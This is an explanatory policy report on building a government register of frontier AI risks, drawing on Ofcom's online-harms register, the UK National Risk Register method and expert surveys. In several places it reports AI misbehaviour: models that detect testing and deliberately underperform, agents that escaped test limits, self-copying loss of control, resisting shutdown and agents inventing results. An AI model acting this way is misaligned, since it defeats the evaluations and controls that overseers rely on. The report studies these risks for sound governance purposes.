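# Could a government body write an authoritative register of frontier AI risks?

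## What is a government risk register, and what would make one authoritative?

A risk register is a maintained list of risks. Each entry describes what could go wrong and how, estimates how likely and how severe it is, and gives the evidence. Companies in many industries keep registers for their own operations, and governments keep them for floods, pandemics and power cuts. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, writes one for online harms under the Online Safety Act, and platforms must take account of it when they assess their own services.

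Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developers are the companies that train them. Britain has no law specific to frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. A register could partly fill that first gap by identifying which harms are possible, though not which are acceptable.

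The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024) promised consultations on a "cross-economy AI risk register", which would have covered AI of every kind. It also argued that legislation should wait until understanding of the risks had matured. On that reasoning, a register comes before a law because it collects what the government learns about the risks.

### Hazards, risks and evaluations

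The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the level of the hazard combined with the likelihood that it will cause harm. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide to workplace safety, illustrates the difference with a wet floor, which is a hazard because someone could slip on it. If a manager blocks off the corridor, the hazard remains but the risk falls, because fewer people can reach the wet floor. If a cleaner mops up the water, that removes both the hazard and the risk.

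An AI model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software is a hazard that already exists. An AI agent finished ahead of roughly 95% of the teams at a major cybersecurity contest in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). How big a risk this ability creates depends mostly on things outside the model, such as who can use it, what the flawed software controls and how fast its owners fix it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, pointed out that automated flaw-finding could help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders find and fix the flaws first. So the same model might raise the risk to a hospital running ten-year-old software and lower it for a bank that installs fixes overnight.

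An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations provide evidence about hazards, but they don't estimate risk. If a model breaks into eight practice networks out of ten, that result doesn't show how many criminals will have the model or what they will attack. Evaluations are also unreliable evidence about the hazard itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, and models that score below their real ability. It adds that when testers find no danger, that doesn't mean the danger is low, particularly if they had little time or access.

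Professional standards disagree about what "risk" means. The general standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, so a delayed product launch is a risk. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). A public register needs the Guide 51 meaning, and anyone who builds one from company documents has to check which meaning the company used.

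The term "frontier AI" has a similar problem. Anderljung and colleagues defined it as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. That definition suits an argument for regulation better than it suits a register, because the register's author would have to decide which models might be dangerous before deciding which ones to examine. The UK government's 2024 definition avoids this circularity by covering models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day, but that boundary keeps moving. A model can drop out of the frontier within months and still be just as useful to a criminal, so a sensible register would keep its entry open.

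### How a register differs from a risk assessment and from a rule

A developer's risk assessment covers what could go wrong with that developer's model. Many developers now publish Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out their plans for making these assessments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously.

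A register that only combined the companies' own assessments would miss risks that extend beyond any one company. Many applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses. A developer could examine its own model carefully and still not discover, for example, that half of a country's hospitals depend on the same three suppliers.

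Somebody also has to keep track of the total risk across developers. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. That is reasonable for a single company, but ten developers could each truthfully report that their model adds only a little while the total rises to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

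A register also differs from a rule, which requires someone to act. Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages: planning the exercise, identifying risks, analysing how likely and how serious they are, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing those that aren't. A register mainly covers identifying and analysing risks. An entry might state that a certain kind of model makes attacks on water companies more likely, but leave open whether Parliament should ban the model, license it or spend money on better defences. The Commons committee wants the government to make those choices and answer to Parliament for them.

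The people who plan a register shape policy well before anyone drafts a rule, because they decide which kinds of harm to count and how bad a harm must be to rate as "severe". If their scale covers deaths and financial losses but not people's loss of control over AI systems, ministers will probably hear little about loss of control.

### Three meanings of "authoritative"

People who call for an authoritative register may mean one that experts believe, one that has legal consequences, or one that companies and officials use in their work. A register can be any one of these without being the others.

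The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing in the field to a document that experts believe but that has no legal force. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and developers can ignore it without breaking the law. Experts' belief is harder to earn on AI risks than in, say, flood forecasting. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Experts who disagree that much will not endorse every number in a register, but they could endorse the method and an honest statement of how uncertain each number is.

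A register with legal force could remain binding after its contents are out of date. Some governments, for example, impose safety duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, and Bengio and colleagues observe that this may undermine the thresholds. A threshold in law still binds companies until someone amends it.

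The best British example of a risk register in use is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, which the government publishes as guidance for emergency planners, businesses and charities. London's planners work out what the national risks mean for London. The Hillingdon Resilience Forum then works out what London's risks mean for one borough in its *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register*. The national register is influential because other people build on it, but this also means that a mistake in it can spread to local registers.

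For frontier AI, experts probably need to believe the register before the law requires companies to act on it. The companies will often know more about their models than the register's author does, and they will notice a wrong entry at once. If the law obliged them to act on entries that their own engineers could show to be mistaken, they would understandably comply only formally where they could and fight the rest in court.

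### The candidates and the five tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier AI and has no regulatory powers. An independent team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila provide the secretariat. CAISI is the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier AI, and it began as an AI safety institute under another name. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The most likely Chinese author is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state internet regulator.

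Five tests help in comparing them. The most obvious is access to models and internal information. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model scored on their own evaluations, and the leading companies also have models stronger than any they sell. Pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before customers can use it, gives an outside body some of what developers have. It can still miss internal use, meaning a company's use of a model for its own purposes, whether or not the model is ever released. Things also go wrong before release. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter, refers to several OpenAI agents that escaped their test limits in July.

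Access is of little use without expertise. The results of an adversarial test vary with who is on the testing team, how many rounds of attack they try and what tools they give the model. Officials who can't tell a rigorous test from a weak one will end up copying the developer's conclusions into the register.

Independence means distance from both developers and ministers. Readers must be able to trust that the register would include an alarming finding without softening it, even if the finding embarrassed a company that the government was courting. That pressure exists in Britain. In a written answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister said that AISI exists to deepen understanding of frontier AI risks, and went on to describe its work as helping the technology deliver growth.

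Speed matters because an entry can become outdated before anyone reads it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. An entry based on the earlier figure would have understated the ability threefold within a year.

The last test is whether the register has legal effect, meaning that its contents oblige someone to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. A public register would be most useful in those cases, because when the two assessments agree, the company's own would have been enough.

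Meeting one of these tests can make it harder to meet another. Review by experts from thirty countries builds trust but takes months. A body that relies on developers' goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient with them. If a register has legal consequences, drafters who expect a court challenge will write more slowly and cautiously. No candidate is likely to do well on all five tests, so it is worth asking whether money or a new law could fix each weakness.

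### Who sees the danger first

Frontier AI has a large information asymmetry, meaning that developers know relevant facts that others lack. They see new capabilities first, sometimes long before anyone else, and employ many of the people who understand them. They have sometimes acted on what they saw. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An author who ignored what developers know would produce a worse register.

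A register that developers wrote alone would have a different fault, because they would be defining the dangers of their own products. They would choose what counted as a harm, how severe it was and how much evidence was enough, and their sales would depend on each answer. Even without lying, a company under pressure from competitors could stop looking once the results were comfortable, and much of the harm it overlooked would fall on people who never bought the product. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection, and proposed disclosure requirements, monitoring and whistleblower protection so that regulators could see what developers were doing. Their paper's contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft (writing for themselves rather than for their employers), so some people in the industry share the worry.

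The developers' lead is only in knowledge of hazards, though. A risk also depends on who wants to do harm and what they could reach, and governments have private information about both. The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, has spoken of rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons, and no model evaluation would have revealed that interest. An accurate entry on AI and cyberattacks would need both the developer's test results and the government's knowledge of attackers and of weak spots in national infrastructure.

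A register needs some information that nobody has. Dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer predicting or noticing them, and researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Requiring developers to disclose everything they know would not fill these gaps.

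## How does Ofcom write its register of risks for online platforms?

Section 98 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to assess the risks to people in the UK from illegal content that users share with one another, illegal content in search results, and content harmful to children. Ofcom must identify which characteristics of a service affect those risks, such as its functions, its users, its business model and the way its owners run it. It must publish its findings in a register, along with risk profiles summarising which features of a service are associated with which harms. The Act requires updates "from time to time" but sets no timetable.

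Section 9 requires any company whose users can see each other's content to assess the risk of illegal content on its own service, and to take account of the relevant risk profile when it does so. According to Ofcom's current guidance, *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2026), a company must update its assessment whenever Ofcom makes a significant change to the profile, and must carry out a further assessment before it makes a significant change to its own service. The guidance also states that if a company's assessment is not "suitable and sufficient", Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

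The duty in section 9 refers to the profiles, a table in the guidance, but not to the register, which runs to more than 470 pages. Companies have a weaker obligation to use the register. Ofcom lists it among the evidence that every company should consider, and warns that neglecting such evidence may make an assessment inadequate.

### One harm, from evidence to duty

Ofcom's register, *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), reports that offenders use encrypted file-sharing services to store and share images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom carried that finding into the risk profile, which lists file sharing as a "risk factor", meaning a characteristic for which Ofcom has evidence of a link to harm. The profile briefly explains that offenders upload the images to one service and post links to them on others.

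A company finds its risk factors by answering yes-or-no questions about its service. If it answers yes to the one about file sharing, it has to consider how file sharing is linked to child abuse images, intimate image abuse, terrorism and illegal weapons. It then looks at evidence about its own service, such as complaints from users, and rates the risk of each kind of harm as negligible, low, medium or high.

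Many of the safety measures in Ofcom's Codes of Practice apply only to services rated medium or high risk. For child abuse images, the measures include hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known images. A company can choose a different measure, but it must record why that measure is good enough.

Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* describes how Ofcom noticed that two services it was already investigating were sending users to Pixeldrain, a file-sharing platform. Ofcom found that Pixeldrain's provider had not taken appropriate measures. The provider redid its risk assessment and introduced a form of hash matching only after Ofcom intervened. Ofcom didn't have to rely on the company to report its own problem, because the first clue came from other websites.

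### How Ofcom gathered and judged the evidence

Ofcom published its first register of illegal harms on 16 December 2024, using evidence gathered over three or four years (the document gives both figures). Parliament had already decided what counted as a harm. The Act lists more than 130 priority offences, which Ofcom sorted into 17 kinds, including terrorism, fraud and human trafficking.

Ofcom asked for evidence in July 2022, published a draft of the register in November 2023 and received 199 responses to it. The final version draws on more than 1,000 sources, including academic papers, police reports, charities' research, information from companies and Ofcom's own surveys. Ofcom judged the sources by their method, robustness, ethics and independence, and by whether their conclusions followed from their findings. Much of the evidence consists of counts of past events. In one Ofcom survey,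 87% of adult internet users said they had come across a scam or fraud online. The children's charity NSPCC reported that police recorded more than 7,000 offences of sexual communication with a child in 2023/24.

Ofcom found little reliable research on some harms, including extreme pornography and illegal weapons. It used its own judgement and research from other countries, and it accepted investigative journalism and even podcasts where academic work was too slow. It did not treat the lack of research as a sign that these harms were rare.

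Ofcom set a higher standard for the profiles, which include only links with strong evidence. Battersea Dogs & Cats Home, an animal charity, objected that companies might not look for animal cruelty if the profiles left out less certain links. Ofcom replied that profiles full of weakly supported links would no longer help companies decide which harms to worry about most. It did add animal cruelty to the risks of livestreaming, because the responses contained enough evidence for that link.

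After the consultation, Ofcom made hundreds of other additions and edits, and it connected new kinds of harm to almost every risk factor in the profile for services where users share content. It also rejected some requests. Ukie, the trade body for the UK games industry, objected to the link between gaming services and child sexual exploitation. Ofcom accepted that gaming services account for a smaller share of reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases, than social media does. But it kept the link because victims of grooming often don't report it and many games let children meet strangers. Ofcom didn't need confidential data to reject the industry's argument, since anyone who plays these games can see how they work.

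The first big revision began in December 2025, when the government made cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images) and encouraging serious self-harm into priority offences, which obliged Ofcom to update its documents. Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) opened a month of consultation on 24 March 2026, and Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) gave the results on 25 June. Ofcom merged self-harm with suicide and gave cyberflashing its own category, for a total of 18 kinds of harm. It also added research on AI chatbots to the chapter on suicide and self-harm. Because the profiles had changed significantly, companies had to update their own assessments. This was a lot of work for a fairly small revision, since the regime covers more than 100,000 services by Ofcom's count.

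### What the first company assessments looked like

In December 2025 Ofcom reported on 104 risk assessments from the companies it supervises, which are mostly the largest or riskiest in their sectors. *What can we learn*, a summary of that report by the law firm Wiggin, lists the common faults. Companies rated their risks as "low" without enough evidence, and some treated a lack of data as proof that nothing was wrong. Many relied on the ages users entered themselves. In 69 of the 104 records, the company did not name the person responsible for online safety. Ofcom praised one games company that had moderators but still rated its risk of hate speech as high because it had many users and many complaints about voice chat.

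Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) is much harsher. The foundation, a suicide prevention charity, points out that only one of 69 illegal-content assessments gave a high rating for suicide offences, and that one major platform rated its risk as low for every harm it assessed. The charity doesn't believe these ratings. In its own research, more than 95% of the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to a 15-year-old's account contained harmful material about suicide, self-harm or depression. Much of the material harmful to children is legal, so the research doesn't directly refute the ratings for suicide offences. But it makes the platforms' low ratings for suicide and self-harm material in their separate children's assessments hard to accept.

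Many of these companies produced poor assessments even though they had a detailed public register to consult and faced large fines. Ofcom asked 11 platforms to revisit their work and five to reconsider particular ratings. The charity complains that Ofcom preferred private discussions to penalties and so, in effect, accepted most of the ratings. Ofcom has since become more formal. Wiggin reports that in 2026 it used its legal powers to demand new assessments from more than 70 of the largest and riskiest sites by 31 July. It has also fined firms that did not answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time.

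### Risks that have no matching measure

Campaigners mostly respect the register but object to what Ofcom does with it. The Online Safety Act Network, a group that follows how the Act works in practice, called the draft register commendable and then compared it with the draft Codes. The network's *Gaps between Ofcom's analysis of causes and impacts of online harm* shows in a table that Ofcom had linked livestreaming to nine kinds of illegal harm, encrypted messaging to ten and recommender systems (software that chooses what users see) to eleven. The draft Codes contained no preventive measure for any of these features. They mostly covered how companies should remove illegal content after it had appeared.

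The gap matters because the Act makes the Codes a "safe harbour". If a company adopts every measure that applies to it, Ofcom must treat it as complying with the related duties. The company could therefore find a serious risk in its own assessment, do nothing about it and still be within the law if the Codes had no measure for that risk. The Network proposed a new measure under which companies would deal with every risk they identified. Airbnb disliked the safe harbour because it feared that companies would follow an overly detailed Code for legal safety instead of investing in something better.

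Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* explains that the regulator wanted enforceable rules quickly, so it began with measures that already had enough evidence behind them and planned to add more. Its guidance encourages companies to go beyond the Codes where risks remain, but doesn't require it. The campaign group 5Rights Foundation objected in *Holes not fixed* that Ofcom had broadly dismissed its concerns about the safe harbour. Ofcom proposed further measures in June 2025, including human moderators for livestreams, and announced stronger rules on child abuse images in November 2026.

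Some critics also think the register itself is incomplete. The Molly Rose Foundation argues it does not adequately cover "Com groups", networks of offenders who groom teenagers into self-harm and suicide. The FBI, Europol and Britain's National Crime Agency have all warned about these groups, so the charity could cite public evidence for its criticism.

### What would carry over to frontier AI

Several parts of Ofcom's procedure would suit frontier AI. A long register could hold all the evidence, including the doubtful parts, while a short profile listed what developers had to consider. Developers could answer simple questions about a model, such as whether it can work for hours without supervision or whether customers can download it and remove its safeguards. Published replies to objections would also help in a field where experts disagree, because readers could see why the register's author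 had rejected a claim.

The duty to reassess before making a significant change would be especially useful in a frontier AI law, since developers release new models every few months. The Act deals with services that people outside the company use, so the AI law would also have to count a developer's internal use of a new model as a significant change.

Evidence like Ofcom's would be much harder to gather for frontier AI. Most of Ofcom's evidence comes from outside the platforms, through victims' complaints, police records of crimes, and researchers who open accounts to see what happens. When a developer finishes training a model, the model's new abilities may not have harmed anybody yet, and its existence may be unknown outside the company. If the developer rated the model as low risk, a charity could not check that rating the way the Molly Rose Foundation checked Instagram's and TikTok's.

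The contrast is weaker for models that are already on sale. Banks and police can count the victims of fraud committed with AI. The register already covers faked audio in scams and AI-generated images of child abuse, using the same kinds of evidence as for other crimes. Online harms can also be hard to observe, particularly when offenders use encrypted messages.

Ofcom had less evidence about search engines than about social media, partly because less public information exists about how search engines operate. Its risk profile for search therefore describes risks in general terms and doesn't list the main harms associated with each feature. An author with only public evidence would probably have to be even vaguer about an unreleased AI model, because outsiders can't query it and look at the results, as anyone can with a search engine.

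Ofcom's 2024 register cited OpenAI's own report on tests of GPT-4, known as the system card, as evidence that early versions of the model could produce advice on self-harm. Ofcom left some of its AI examples out of the detailed analysis because the evidence was limited, and promised to keep monitoring them. Waiting is reasonable for harms that happen often, because better evidence soon arrives, but waiting for a strong record of harm would be a terrible policy if a model might help someone build a biological weapon. A government body writing a frontier AI profile would need to include some risks on weaker evidence than Ofcom accepts, and tell developers plainly how weak that evidence was.

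A power like Ofcom's to demand information would fill part of the gap. AISI has no such power, so a British register of frontier AI risks as broad as Ofcom's would probably need new legislation. A regulator also has to check the answers it gets. Ofcom can compare a platform's rating with police records and independent research. For an unreleased model, officials would need to run their own tests or see the developer's raw results, because a second written assurance from the same company would add little.

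A register of frontier AI risks would also cover far fewer companies than Ofcom's does. Ofcom can study many services with the same feature and describe the risk without singling out a provider, and it stresses that its use of research on a particular service is not a judgement on that provider. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so readers could often guess which one an entry described. That company would have a strong reason to contest the wording, and might be the only party with the data to settle the dispute.

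Ofcom also had a list of harms to start from. When Ukie or Google disagreed with Ofcom, they argued about evidence and about which services were risky, because Parliament had already settled that grooming and fraud were crimes. No such list exists for frontier AI. If Parliament didn't write one, the body writing the register would have to decide what counts as a harm. For example, it would have to decide whether a model resisting being switched off is a harm in itself or only a warning sign, and it would face objections to that choice before anyone had looked at the evidence.

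## What would an entry on frontier AI have to contain?

Once the author of a register has decided what counts as a harm, each entry has to explain how an AI model could lead to it. An entry such as "AI could help hackers attack the power grid" is too vague for a grid engineer to know which attack to prepare for, or for a developer to know which ability to test for.

A usable entry needs at least nine fields. The table fills them in for an attack on an electricity operator, with invented contents.

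| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | A model that can find and exploit flaws in industrial control software |
| Capability needed | Carrying out a break-in of many steps with little human help |
| Who or what causes the harm | A criminal group that wants a ransom |
| Path from model to harm | The group gets round the model's refusals, enters the operator's office network, reaches the control systems and cuts the supply |
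| Existing safeguards | The developer blocks suspicious accounts; the operator separates its control systems from its office network |
| Likelihood | 1–5% over two years |
| Severity | Moderate: a town loses power for a day |
| Confidence | Low, because nobody has measured how much the model helps real attackers |
| What would change the score | A model completes the whole attack on a replica network, or police find a group trying it |

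An entry needs separate fields for the hazard and the person who exploits it, or the same event may appear in the register twice. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The researchers acknowledge that an AI model helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

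Ziosi and colleagues add that a risk register should record its scope and assumptions, how its author identified each risk, and what changed between versions. The version history would be especially useful for frontier AI. If a score rises, readers need to know whether models have improved or the author has changed the method.

### How the UK scores national risks

Assessors for the National Risk Register score a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off essential services for several weeks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Under the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, the department that owns a risk assesses its likelihood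 and impact. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the assessments.

Likelihood has five bands, numbered 1 to 5: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each boundary is five times the one below it, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two and still have a fair chance of landing in the right band. That suits AI, where most estimates will be rough. The percentages cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because those threats can change much more quickly.

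Impact also has five levels: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Assessors consider seven kinds of consequence (human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment) and base the score mainly on the most severe. For example, they rate the impact of a future pandemic as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%, assuming that up to half the population falls ill.

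Choosing the scenario first gives the assessors something definite to estimate. This works well for floods, because centuries of floods help to show which extremes are highly unlikely. Experts disagree about which extremes are highly unlikely for an AI system that escapes human control, and some think it could kill a large part of humanity. Whoever writes the scenario for that entry will therefore largely determine its severity score before the scoring begins.

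### Where AI appears in the national documents

The 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. In the guide, AI appears mostly as something that makes other risks worse. For example, it can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out. This edition has a new entry on "digital resilience failure" and two on data infrastructure, but none of the risks described in the guide as most significant is an AI risk in its own right.

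The government classes AI itself, like climate change, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Whenever the register is updated, the officials responsible for each sudden risk must show how chronic risks such as AI affect that risk. An AI-assisted attack on the grid would therefore count towards the score for a cyber attack. A reader who saw only that score couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI.

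Loss of control fits this arrangement badly, because an AI model copying itself out of a company's computers would be a sudden event requiring an emergency response. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, replied that the government keeps all risks under review and pointed out that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

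The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 risks. Its four pages on frontier AI contain a definition, current evidence, vulnerabilities, examples of government action and possible futures. A diagram connects AI to other risks, including a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, with the comment that frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons. The entry has no score for likelihood or severity. The government explains that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective.

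### An Australian study of five AI threats

In 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors applied the UK's method to AI. Its study drew on 64 experts. They came from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). For each of five threats, the experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be. Moderate harm began at about nine deaths or A$20 million in economic costs, and catastrophic harm meant more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion.

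The table gives results from Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, and an open-weight model is one that anyone can download and alter.

| Threat | Meaning | Experts who thought moderate or worse harm likely (a chance of 55% or more) | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs if it happened |
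| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable agent actions | An agent tries to do its task but makes errors or invents results | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently pursues a goal its user didn't intend | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | Someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model gives more people the expertise to make, say, biological or cyber weapons | 33% | 77% |
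| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, for example because it copies itself | 18% | 74% |

The experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, although other threats scored higher for likelihood and loss of control had the highest typical severity. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reported a 40–50% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause harm within five years, with 201 to 1,000 deaths a year or A$2–20 billion in damage if they did. It put loss of control at 10–20%, and described it as comparable in both likelihood and consequence to a pandemic in the UK's assessment.

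That comparison is weak because the UK's figure for a pandemic is the chance of a catastrophic scenario, while the Australian figure for loss of control is the chance of any harm from about nine deaths upwards. The experts rated severity in a separate question, so the chance of a catastrophe could be much lower than 10–20%. The "catastrophic" rating also has no upper limit, so an accident that killed 1,500 people would get the same severity rating as a disease that infected half the country.

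The study also assessed every threat over five years, while the UK assesses malicious ones over two. If the annual risk is constant, a 40–50% chance over five years is an 18–24% chance over two. That change alone would move access to dangerous capabilities from band 5 to band 4, at least for the part that involves deliberate attacks.

The five threats overlap. If a terrorist downloads an open-weight model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to make a pathogen, the case belongs under both open-weight misuse and dangerous capabilities. Good Ancestors also campaigns for an Australian AI law. That doesn't make the experts wrong, but a government would want to repeat the exercise with a panel it chose itself.

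### Why a bigger panel doesn't settle the number

The study by Saeri and colleagues was larger and more elaborate. Its experts rated the risks anonymously over three rounds, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. On average they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The confidence interval around that average, 16.9% to 26.4%, crosses the boundary between the UK's two highest likelihood bands.

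Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Small changes in the definitions could move a risk across a threshold. Their definition of catastrophe covers very different events, including a software failure that costs $100 billion without killing anyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a different panel, and its figures are hard to reconcile with these. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 15% by that year. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher probability to a catastrophe with a million deaths over about the same period. This may be partly because Saeri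 and colleagues also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, and didn't require a single event. Still, if a government copied either number into a register, its risk score would depend on which survey it chose.

### A worked example: attacks on an electricity operator

The register's author could calculate a risk's probability from parts that other people can check, instead of asking experts for a final number. Suppose attackers make four serious attempts on an electricity operator in two years, the assessment period for a malicious risk, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 3.9%. For *n* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

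The numbers in the table are purely illustrative.

| Attempts in two years | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success | Likelihood band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1% | 3.9% | 3 (1–5%) |
| 4 | 3% | 11.5% | 4 (5–25%) |
| 12 | 1% | 11.4% | 4 (5–25%) |
| 12 | 3% | 30.6% | 5 (above 25%) |

If a new model triples each attacker's chance of success, the entry moves from band 3 to band 4. It moves by almost the same amount if attackers become no more skilled but three times as many groups try because of the model. If both happen, the entry reaches band 5, even though the operator's defences are as good as before.

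A single score would hide which of the two had changed, and the remedies are different. Stricter checks on who can use a model might reduce the number of attempts, but they would do little about a skilled state team that already has its own copy. The operator would need better defences against that team.

Model evaluations can help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but evidence on the number of attempts has to come from elsewhere. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reported that the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The centre believed that about three quarters were linked to states. But the total covers every sector and only the incidents the centre dealt with, so dividing it by the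 number of operators would not be enough to estimate how many attempts each one faces.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all twelve groups rely on the same software flaw, they will probably succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success would then be close to 3% (band 3) instead of 30.6%.

An entry's scores also depend on what counts as success. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that an earlier edition of the national register rated the combined impact of cyber attacks on infrastructure as "moderate", but rated a failure of the national electricity transmission system as "catastrophic". If only one in fifty successful break-ins leads to a national failure, twelve attempts with a 3% chance of success each give about a 0.7% chance of that failure, which is band 2. The register could therefore correctly list the threat from the same attackers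 using the same model as either a likely event of moderate severity or an unlikely catastrophe, as long as the entry stated which event it was scoring.

### Which fields could an author fill in today?

The hazard and the capability needed are the easiest parts of an entry to fill in, because developers and outside testers already run evaluations. But the results depend on how the testers work, and Ziosi and colleagues add that even small changes in a prompt's wording can alter them. An entry should therefore record the test conditions beside the score.

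Most developers currently use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specific safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe these thresholds as a stand-in for risk that often leaves out who the attackers are. Older industries can state risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Engineers can work with such figures because they have long experience of how their safety systems fail, and there is no comparable experience with frontier AI.

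An author could describe several paths from a model to a harm but could not claim to have found them all. Databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that attracted public attention. Many harms also appear only after other companies have built a model into their own products.

Safeguards are harder to rate than to list, because many are recent and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. Their value also depends on how the developer releases the model. Good Ancestors cites research from July 2025 in which open-weight (downloadable) models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests before their safeguards were removed and about 95% afterward. An entry on such a model should therefore give almost no credit for its refusals.

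To estimate how much a model adds to a risk, the author also needs a baseline, like the 1% chance of success in the electricity example. Some developers compare a new model with human performance, others with their own previous model, a competitor's model or an earlier state of the world. A model may add very little to what attackers could do last month but a great deal to what they could do in 2022. The register would have to use the same baseline for every developer.

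Severity is easier to estimate for some entries than for others. Electricity engineers know a lot about what blackouts do, but nobody has experience of an AI system that has permanently escaped human control. Likelihood is the hardest field to fill, because it combines the uncertainties in the others.

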